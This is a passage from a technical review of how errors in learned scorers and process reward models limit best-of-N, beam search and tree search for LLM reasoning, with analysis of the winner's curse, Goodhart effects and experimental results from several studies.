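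| Gap divided by noise, $\Delta/\sigma$ | $\hat n$ from the formula | Widest beam with $k^2 \le \hat n$ | Largest pool using the exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 440 |

The formula's limits on pool size are too low because it uses $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian errors. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-N, notes that this is an upper bound. The bound is loose for small pools. Even after correcting for this, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool, since the limit grows exponentially with the square of $\Delta/\sigma$.

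### The test with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues then ran beam search with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared the policy's own perplexity as a scorer with Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on mathematics. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so lower is better. They capped the depth at 24 steps and ran every setting three times. At width 1 the policy generates only one sample per step, so the scorer has no influence.

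| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

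The comparison is good evidence that the scorer determines whether a wider beam improves accuracy, because the policy and the algorithm stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ for either scorer, and they inferred the useful widths (1 for perplexity, at least 4 for the PRM) from the same accuracies that the formula was meant to predict. With the PRM, accuracy had not clearly started to fall by width 4, the widest beam their compute allowed, so the experiment never reached the predicted turning point for the better scorer. The declines under perplexity are also uncertain. Llama's drop of 5.4 points is the difference between a result with a standard error of 1.3 and one with a standard error of 3.4.

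They also examined Mistral's search on high-school biology, where a beam of width 4 solved 59.7% of questions and a single sample solved 63.0%. In one case, a path to the wrong answer scored about −3.04 and a path to the right one about −3.05, a difference of 0.009. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. Among 25 questions that the single sample got right and the wide beam got wrong, the wide beam's path consistently had the higher score. A wider beam raises the score of the chosen path whether or not the answer is right, so this last result is limited evidence of overrating.

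### One correct candidate, or a constant share

The model has exactly one correct candidate in a pool of any size, so the correct share falls from 25% with four candidates to 1% with 100. But a policy that writes a correct step 20% of the time does so however many samples the search draws, so a pool of 100 contains about 20 correct steps.

The difference reverses the result. The next table gives the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct when $\Delta = 2\sigma$. In the last two columns, each candidate is correct with probability 0.2, and true quality is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one.

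| Pool size | Exactly one correct: top candidate correct | 20% correct: top candidate correct | 20% correct: average top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 82% | 51% | 0.88 |
| 16 | 59% | 84% | 1.43 |
| 100 | 32% | 98% | 1.93 |

With a constant share, enlarging the pool keeps raising the average true quality of the chosen candidate, though by less and less. Its score is still inflated. At 100 candidates, the top score averages 1.93, while the true quality averages 0.98.

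Even the falling column does not show that choosing by score does harm. With one correct candidate among 100, the top-scoring candidate is correct 32% of the time, against 1% for a random pick. In a pool of 28, where the best wrong score matches the correct score on average, the correct candidate still comes first half the time, while a random pick finds it 4% of the time. The column falls because larger pools contain more wrong candidates. Dalal and colleagues describe one correct candidate as the hardest case and their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. Both descriptions are sound, but they don't support the stronger statement that search beyond the limit degrades performance.

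The result for a constant share is more general than the 20% example. Suppose the candidates are independent draws from the same policy, and every score has independent Gaussian noise of the same size. The expected true quality of a candidate with score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid r] = r + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log p(r)$$

where $p(r)$ is the density of scores in the pool. This is Tweedie's formula, which geneticists use to correct inflated effect sizes, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes. Differentiating it shows that expected quality rises with the score at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(\mu \mid r)/\sigma^2$, which cannot be negative. Enlarging the pool raises the top score, and so it cannot lower the expected quality of the winner.

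*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* separates real gain from inflation for the case where true quality is also Gaussian. The split depends on $h^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If $h^2$ is one half, the best of ten candidates scores 1.54 standard deviations above the average, of which 0.77 is real and 0.77 is error. The best of 100 scores 2.51 above, of which about 1.25 is real, so the real gain and the error both grow as more candidates are compared.

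### What makes quality fall

The general condition for a decline appears in a study of robot planning, Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner weights each candidate in proportion to $e^{\eta R}$, so a higher $\eta$ means a harder search for high scores. The average true quality under these weights changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[\mu] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(\mu, R)$$

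Searching harder helps exactly as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the candidates the planner already favors. A scorer can rank the pool well overall but reverse the order near the top. Independent Gaussian noise with the same variance for every candidate never causes this, but other errors can.

One cause is that the scorer makes larger errors on some candidates than on others. Suppose 90% of candidates are routine steps with a quality of 0.6, which the scorer judges with a standard error of 0.1. The other 10% are unusual steps with a quality of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.5. The scorer is unbiased for both. A random candidate has an average quality of 0.56, and the best-scoring of ten has almost the same, 0.55. But the best-scoring of 100 averages about 0.35, and the best-scoring of 1,000 averages 0.20, because it is nearly always an unusual step that the scorer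 has overrated. Learned scorers plausibly behave this way, because they are trained on many routine steps and few unusual ones.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian distribution, have a similar effect even when every candidate faces the same distribution of errors. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, contains something that makes the scorer return an enormous value. A pool of ten includes such a candidate 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time. As the pool grows, the winner's quality rises at first, but it then falls back to the pool's average, because in very large pools the winner is nearly always one of these candidates.

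In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this for a model trained on a learned reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they expect that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. A PRM that outputs a probability can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, since its scores stop at 1, but it can cause a similar problem by giving a wrong step a score of 0.99.

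Systematic errors are the most serious cause. A systematic error recurs every time the scorer rates the same text, as with step C's score of 0.80, whereas a random error changes each time. Most learned scorers always give the same text the same score, so nearly all their errors are systematic in this sense. The "noise" in the formulas only describes how the errors vary between sampled candidates.

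Sampling and scoring each candidate separately doesn't make the errors in a pool independent, although Dalal and colleagues reason that it does. If a policy makes the same algebra mistake in six of 16 samples and the scorer overlooks it, all six get the same undeserved credit. A search that builds on its highest-scoring candidates then generates more text of the same kind, so the overrated share of the pool grows.

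Bakshi and Bose proved that, if errors have a spread of $\sigma$ across $N$ candidates, the top candidate can be overrated by as much as $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$ relative to the pool. This worst case occurs when almost all the error falls on one candidate. For 256 candidates, the limit is about $16\sigma$, while independent Gaussian errors give a maximum of about $2.8\sigma$.

This also suggests a different reading of the perplexity results. A scorer that is pure noise selects candidates at random, which should leave accuracy flat if the policy is steady, and accuracy did stay flat for Qwen. If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, low perplexity must have been correlated with wrong steps among the candidates, which is a systematic error.

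### Dead ends over many steps

A search over reasoning steps makes its choice again and again. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, calculated how likely it is to go wrong at least once. They call an unfinished solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. The others are dead ends. Suppose a pool contains $N_v$ viable candidates and $N_d$ dead ends, and a greedy search keeps the one with the highest PRM score. Then for any number $\lambda$,

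$$\Pr(\text{dead end chosen}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_v}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_d}\right]$$

$\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, $\sigma$ is the size of the random error, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead any viable candidate has over any dead end before random error is added. This lead includes both true value and the PRM's systematic errors.

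The two factors in the bound are the probabilities of two events that together ensure a dead end wins. The first event is that every viable candidate's random error stays below $\lambda$. The second is that at least one dead end's error exceeds $\Gamma + \lambda$, which is enough to overcome any lead. The bound is strongest at the $\lambda$ that makes the product of the two probabilities largest.

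With $\Gamma = 2\sigma$, one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, the lower bound on the probability of choosing a dead end is 20%. If the lead is exactly $2\sigma$ in every pairing, the true probability is 41%, so the bound is loose but still informative. With eight of each, the bound falls to 0.3%. The ratio of viable candidates to dead ends matters far more than the total number of candidates, so a PRM is least able to prevent this error when the policy is weak and most of its proposals are dead ends.

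Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM's random error stays the same or shrinks as the solution gets longer, since later steps are closer to the answer. The risk of failure still builds up, because a greedy search has to choose a viable candidate at every step. If the risk of choosing one that isn't viable is at least 2% per step, at least 38% of searches hit a dead end within 24 steps. If it is at least 20% per step, no more than 11% of searches complete ten steps without hitting one.

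A beam of width $w$ fails at a step only if it drops every viable candidate, so in the bound at least $w$ dead ends must exceed the cutoff. In the pool with one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, a beam of width four lowers the bound from 20% to 5%. Keeping several candidates protects much less if their errors rise together, so Joo and Klabjan propose a maximin method that favors dissimilar candidates.

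The theorem defines a dead end as a prefix that makes a correct answer impossible. Hardly any text meets this definition, because a model can write "that was wrong, start again" after almost any mistake. The theorem is more useful if a dead end means a prefix from which the policy rarely recovers. Under that looser definition, though, multiplying over steps overstates the danger for models that often catch their own mistakes, and for searches such as MCTS that can return to an earlier branch.

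### Robot planners under harder search

Researchers can't tell from theory alone which errors real scorers make, so they need a task where they can compare the learned score with the true one. Bakshi and Bose used simulated robots. At each step, their planner sampled 256 short action sequences close to what a policy cloned from recorded data would do. It rated each sequence with a reward model trained on preference labels, averaged the sequences with more weight on the higher-rated ones, and carried out the first action of the average. The planner predicted the results of actions with the true simulator, so the failures that a perfect scorer avoided came from the learned scorer.

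The table gives the true return, the robot's real score on the task. Gentle search spreads the weight over many sequences, and hard search puts nearly all of it on the highest-rated ones.

| Task and labels for the scorer | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
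| Hopping (Hopper), 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

These declines are clear. With the human labels, gentle search opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs and hard search in none. In hopping, scorer error alone can't explain the decline, because return dropped from 575 to 396 under harder search even with the perfect scorer. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead and did not predict the hopper's falls. In another task, opening a window, harder search helped with every scorer.

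The usual check, accuracy on held-out preferences, did not reveal the problem. The scorer trained on human labels agreed with 97% of these preferences, the highest share of any scorer trained, but it was the worst for planning. The 500-label drawer scorer had 88% test accuracy, but its ratings of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The test pairs included easy comparisons, whereas the planner had to rank sequences that were nearly alike. The human labellers had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and control experiments suggested that the missing information was in those pairs.

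Adding candidates also lowered the return when Bakshi and Bose used best-of-N to choose single actions for the drawer with a scorer trained on 500 pairs. The return fell from 755 for one random candidate to 530 for the best of 16. A scorer trained on 2,000 pairs improved on the random candidate at every N. What the training pairs cover seems to matter as much as their number. In the planner, replacing half of the 500 drawer labels with labels on the planner's own attempts raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

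On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's rating of what the robot actually did rose while the true return fell, and the arm ended up in a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover. With human labels, and on the plate task, the rating fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse, with the planner repeatedly choosing sequences that the scorer rated highly in advance but lower once the robot had carried them out. A developer who watched only the scorer's rating would have noticed a problem in these cases, but not on the drawer task with synthetic labels.

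### Game drafting, where the claims held up

Before a match of Heroes of the Storm, two teams ban some of the game's 90 heroes and take turns choosing ten in total. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, trained a value network on 1.87 million of these drafts to predict the winner, then used MCTS to draft teams based on its predictions. In 63% of the teams drafted by the search, at least one trio of heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams.

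Segan and colleagues tested the network on 260,539 later games between people and found that its main error was a winner's curse. The tenth of teams whose combination of heroes it rated highest won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether the combination was rare or common. Overall, the network was no more wrong about rare teams than about common ones.

To measure how much the errors hurt the search, they built simulated versions of the game in which every team has a known strength. Giving the search the true values raised its chance of winning by 1.6 points on average (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6), so the errors had been leading it to worse moves. But when they retrained the network in one of these simulations and searched with it, its predictions showed no sign of inflation, averaging 0.6 points below the truth (interval −1.8 to 0.2).

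The optimizer's curse applies to unbiased estimates, so this result need not contradict it. Ben-Haim notes that the curse disappears if the chooser first combines each estimate with prior knowledge, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average. A network trained on over a million games to predict results already makes some of this adjustment. The search's teams were also less extreme than the human teams that showed the curse. The network's estimate of the advantage from their combinations was about 2 points, compared with 10 for the top tenth of human teams.

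The result depended on careful training. An earlier version of the network was overconfident because its input statistics included the outcome of the game it was predicting. When search used that version, the network's scores for the teams rose while scores from independent models fell.

Forbidding rare trios during play did not solve the problem. In most settings it made the search lose 2.2 to 2.7 points, more than the network's errors did. However, the simulated worlds are less reliable for unusual teams. When Segan and colleagues refitted their model of the game to outcomes drawn from one of these worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true strength for 89 to 90% of human teams but for only 63 to 89% of the teams the search chose.

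## Errors in the scores given to unfinished solutions

Segan and colleagues trained their network on games whose winners were on record. Nobody has a comparable record of how good a half-finished piece of reasoning is, so developers have to construct a target for the scorer to learn. Each way of constructing one measures something slightly different from the value a search needs.

### How a scorer gets its targets

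The most direct training target for a model that scores unfinished solutions is a human judgment. For PRM800K, the best-known collection of such judgments, annotators marked each step of model-written mathematics solutions as good, neutral or bad. These labels are expensive and require skilled people, so developers often derive labels from final answers, which a program can compare with a known solution.

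The simplest way to label unfinished solutions, which Feng and colleagues used for their value network, is to mark every prefix (the text up to some step) right or wrong according to how its solution ended. A correct prefix is then marked wrong whenever the policy makes a later mistake that leads to a wrong answer. These errors average out for prefixes that many solutions share, but a long prefix usually occurs only once, so its label isn't averaged with any others.

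Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, spent more computation on each label. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a "completer" model wrote eight continuations from each step, and a program compared their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_8$ with the known answer $a^*$. This gives two possible labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_j\,\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

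A step's soft label is the share of its continuations that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels. They acknowledged that defining the labels this way adds some noise.

The choice of label changes what the PRM learns. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the PRM's output $r$ and the label $y$, which is $-[y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)]$. Over many similar prefixes, the best possible $r$ is their average label. For soft labels, that average is the completer's chance of success, $p$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as this kind of success probability. For hard labels, the average is $1-(1-p)^8$, the chance that at least one of eight completions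 succeeds. A prefix from which the completer succeeds 20% of the time should then score 0.83, one with a 50% chance 0.996, and one with a 90% chance almost exactly 1. These scores rank the prefixes correctly, but the last two differ by only 0.004, so a tiny error in the PRM can reverse their order.

A language model can also supply the labels by judging each step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither human labels nor known answers. They trained a PRM to locate the first error in each solution, and rewarded it according to the probability a language model assigned to the resulting "correct" and "incorrect" marks. Their PRM was competitive with several supervised ones at choosing among eight solutions. But when the language model rated a batch of solutions together, it could give a very high score for placing the first error at the same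 step in all of them, wherever the errors actually were, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label depends on the completer as much as on the step. Suppose a solution contains the line 13 × 7 = 81. If the completer corrects this to 91 further down and reaches the right answer, the wrong line gets a good label. A correct line gets a bad label if the completer can't solve the rest of the problem. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a PRM trained on such labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer.

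*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven completers wrote the rollouts. A larger completer was not reliably better. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A stronger completer more often reaches the right answer from a correct step, but it also more often recovers from a wrong one. When a second model removed the successes that depended on correcting the step being labelled, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

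Whether the remaining disagreement is an error depends on the scorer's purpose. Xie and colleagues argue that a step is right or wrong regardless of who continues from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which should predict success. A search needs the prediction to decide which branches to keep. If its policy usually corrects an error such as 13 × 7 = 81, dropping that branch is a mistake. But the prediction must be for the policy that will continue the solution, and the completer used to estimate success is often a different model.

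Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on several kinds of labels and gave each PRM two tests. In the first, it picked one of eight solutions. In the second, a benchmark called ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines the PRM's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Accuracy when choosing among eight | F1 for finding the first error |
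|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Among the last three rows, the PRMs that were better at finding errors were worse at choosing answers. This fits the idea that training on rollout labels teaches a PRM to predict success, while training on human labels teaches it to judge correctness, although the differences in the third column are small. None of the four beat taking the most frequent of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

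Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs often gave the final step, where the answer appears, the lowest score in the solution. The scores from such a PRM mainly reflect the finished answer. This hardly matters for best-of-N, but a search needs the scores of earlier steps. To train their own PRM, Zhang and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% of solutions for which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was.

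Choosing among several solutions with a scorer trained on noisy labels can be less accurate than taking the policy's single greedy answer. Xie and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on rollouts from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, then used it to choose among eight solutions from a different, 14-billion-parameter policy. Average accuracy on four problem sets was 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for a single greedy answer from the same policy. After they cleaned the labels and retrained the PRM, accuracy rose to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting at 75.8%. On average, 81.8% of problems had at least one correct solution among the eight, so the retrained PRM still failed to select an available correct solution on about 6% of problems.

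### Text unlike the training data

A PRM trained on human labels can still make errors when it scores solutions from a different policy than the one that produced its training data. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a PRM on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled GPT-4 solutions, and used it to score solutions from a PaLM 2 model. The PRM's mistakes were easy to exploit even with best-of-N, which they attributed to differences between the two models' solutions. They then switched to labels from rollouts of their own policy.

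Search moves the text further from the PRM's training data, because it selects for high scores, while the training solutions were sampled without search. Snell and colleagues found that some searches with the new PRM ended in repetitive steps carrying little information, and others produced complete solutions of only one or two steps. The PRM's training data presumably contained few examples of either.

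Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found a more extreme case with a method that repeatedly rewrites a whole solution. CodeLlama-13B wrote Python programs to solve school mathematics problems, rated them by its probability of answering "Yes" when asked if they were correct, and revised them. It often copied a program without fixing it and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the rating, but the resulting program no longer ran. Accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for the first greedy attempt. It rose to 42.2% when Chen and colleagues gave a score of zero to programs that failed to run and showed the scorer the output of the others.

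### Tree search against best-of-8 on 23 problem sets

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether intermediate scores are good enough to guide a search. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues built for that model family as the scorer. The 23 problem sets ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

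| Method | How it uses scores of unfinished solutions | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Searches that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score of last step | not at all | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, width 4 | keeps the best four at each step | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | keeps the best one at each step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | keeps the best one at each step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
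| MCTS | not at all | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | always extends the best one in the whole tree | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

MCTS did not use intermediate scores here because each simulation ran a rollout to the end and backed up the PRM's score for the finished solution. Its average understates how well it did because of one set, MMLU-STEM, where MCTS solved 31.7% and best-of-8 solved 74.0%, a much larger gap than on the other sets. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods, so the main objection to MCTS is that it generated about 11 times as many tokens for similar accuracy.

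Greedy search was about one point worse than best-of-8, a barely significant difference. Going from 6 to 20 candidates more than tripled the number of tokens and left accuracy slightly lower.

Cinquin and colleagues also built a method that searches for the highest-scoring next step more systematically. If $m$ is the best score so far and $f$ is the unknown score of the next sample, the method keeps sampling as long as

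$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,f-m)] > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a sample. In other words, it stops when another attempt is unlikely to raise the score by enough to be worthwhile. This would be a good strategy if the PRM ranked steps correctly. The two versions solved 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly below best-of-8.

Best-first search relies on intermediate scores even more heavily than greedy search, because it compares solutions of different lengths, such as two steps and nine, while greedy search only compares steps at the same depth. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, an early state will outrank most of its descendants, and the search will keep adding branches near the top of the tree. The results are consistent with this. Only 52.7% of searches reached an answer, and the solutions averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.7 for best-of-8. Most of the answers reached were right,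 since 46.0% of all problems ended in a correct answer. Much of the collapse therefore came from searches that didn't finish, and less from wrong answers.

Best-of-8 uses the PRM's scores for one decision, a choice among finished solutions. Greedy search uses them for about nine decisions, mostly about solutions that are far from finished, and it cannot reverse any of its choices. A wrong score can make greedy search miss every solution that begins with the rejected step, whereas best-of-8 loses only one candidate. Beam search is in between, because the correct branch only has to stay among the top four.

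### How much the scores reveal before the end

Cinquin and colleagues calculated the correlation between the PRM's score at each step and whether the final answer was correct. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They read this as a sign that the PRM had not learned which steps deserve credit for the outcome.

Some of the decline would occur even with a perfect scorer. Early in a solution the outcome is still open, and no score can predict it with certainty. If a scorer always gives the exact success probability $p$, its correlation with the outcome is

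$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(p)}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability and $\mathrm{sd}(p)$ is its standard deviation across prefixes. At the end of a solution every $p$ is 0 or 1, and the correlation is 1. If early prefixes have an average chance of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it can't exceed 0.44. A correlation of 0.37 ten steps from the end might therefore be close to the best possible. The figure of 0.5 near the end is much harder to excuse, because by then the answer is nearly settled. Coverage with eight samples was 79.8%, so best-of-8 missed about seven points' worth of problems for which it had a correct solution.

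*PRM-BAS* (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) for reasoning about images and text, and the model's training loss was highest on early steps. This may mean that early steps are hard to judge, or only that their outcomes are still uncertain. Either way, early scores carry less information about the outcome, even though early decisions remove the largest parts of the search tree.

The correlation was also lower on unfamiliar problems. For the score of the last step, it was 0.71 on MATH, one of the two sets whose training problems were used to train the PRM, and as low as 0.14 on other sets. About 30 steps from the end, the correlation was low on every set, and this difference mostly disappeared. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one policy and one PRM, but they expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to behave similarly.

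### Discarding every valid path

Pruning can discard the best solutions even when every value estimate is exact. Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. Every program the policy writes from opening A passes 60% of the tests. From opening B, half the programs pass all the tests and half pass none, for an average of 50%. A beam search of width one keeps A because its average is higher, and so never finds a perfect program. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails for this reason unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the solution. The value function gives the policy's average result, but a search that will keep choosing among later steps needs an estimate of what the best continuations can achieve.

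Ordinary scoring errors add to the problem when the estimates are learned. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often beam search discards every valid path (what Joo and Klabjan call a viable candidate). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided the search with either a value network trained on final outcomes or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. A beam of width $b$ extended each of its paths in eight ways, kept the $b$ highest-scoring ones, and ended with $b$ complete solutions. They compared its coverage with that of $b$ independent samples.

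The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the MATH problems. A positive number means beam search had higher coverage. Level 5 is the hardest. In the last two rows, the training data left out all problems of the level tested.

| Problems | Value network, 1 solution | Value network, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
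| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search had higher coverage than repeated sampling in every comparison with one solution, but lower coverage in all of them with 32. Its coverage was still rising at that point, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. When the value network guided the search, the gap at 32 solutions widened steadily with difficulty and widened further on unfamiliar levels. With the PRM, the gap was larger but changed little on unfamiliar levels. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data hurt the PRM. The PRM also learned from solutions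 that a different model had completed successfully, while the value network learned from the successes of the policy it guided.

The comparison counts finished solutions, not the text generated along the way. With a beam of width one, the policy writes eight candidates at every step, so each finished solution takes roughly as much text as eight complete samples. If both methods generated the same amount of text, beam search's early lead might shrink or vanish. Its deficit at 32 is more serious once text is counted, because it generated about eight times as much.

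To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches guided by the value network, with a beam size of 8 and 64 candidates per step. They counted a candidate as valid if at least one rollout from it reached the right answer, out of 4 rollouts for GSM8K and 16 for MATH. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches had generated valid candidates at some step and discarded them all. In the rest, the policy had not generated any.

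This definition of "valid" is generous. A candidate with only a 5% chance of success per rollout passes a 16-rollout test 56% of the time, and ranking such a candidate low is only a small mistake. The percentages are therefore better evidence that some route to the answer was usually available than that the scorer ranked a good one too low.

Two further experiments add evidence that the scorer is at fault. In the first, Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates for the opening step to as many as 256. The share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising, but the share for which the scorer kept a valid one levelled off or fell. The scorer failed mostly where valid candidates were rare, as Joo and Klabjan's bound predicts.

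In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly selected which candidates to keep, with probabilities that depended only slightly on the scores. At the highest setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be kept than one with a score of 0. This nearly random selection kept a valid path more often than the value network's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on both unfamiliar levels. The scores may still have contained information. Only one of the eight candidates kept has to be valid, and the eight top-rated ones may resemble one another and share the same mistake, while eight random ones are more varied.

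### Coverage and the answer a user receives

Coverage overstates the usefulness of repeated sampling when nothing can identify the right answer. If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct, 32 independent samples will include a correct one for 81% of such problems, but a solution picked from them at random will still be correct 5% of the time. A beam search that reaches the answer on only 40% of problems, but ends with mostly correct solutions when it does, would be far more useful to someone who needs one answer.

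Yu and colleagues themselves note that coverage is the final success rate in areas such as theorem proving, where a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. For those tasks, their results are strong evidence against pruning with a learned scorer. For a mathematics question with no answer key, the deficits of 20 to 40 points are an upper estimate of what a user would lose by choosing beam search, and the user could lose nothing or even gain.

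Gaps are much smaller in studies that compare the answers finally chosen. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, beam search solved 71.9% of problems. Eight samples included a correct answer for 79.8%, but best-of-8, in which the PRM selects one of the samples, solved 72.7%. Repeated sampling's lead over beam search therefore fell from almost eight points to less than one when the PRM selected the answer.

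### Two studies from 2024 and what followed

In an early study, Chen and colleagues asked how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be worthwhile. They compared tree search with re-ranking, their name for best-of-N, on school mathematics and on translating questions into SQL database queries. To control accuracy, they simulated a scorer with access to the right answer, which returned the correct score $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at $\tau = 0.8$ and below, but its performance rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to do better than re-ranking.

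The design of their tree search helps explain the steep rise. The search rated each new step by the highest score among its rollouts, so one inverted score was enough to make a bad step look perfect. In the mathematics task, where a wrong program should score 0, five wrong rollouts contain at least one false 1 with probability 41% at $\tau = 0.9$ and 67% at $\tau = 0.8$. With 20 rollouts, the probabilities are 88% and 99%. Averaging the scores would have made the search much less sensitive to these errors, so 90% is not a general threshold for tree search. The simulated errors were also independent of the text, while real scorers tend to repeat their errors on similar programs.

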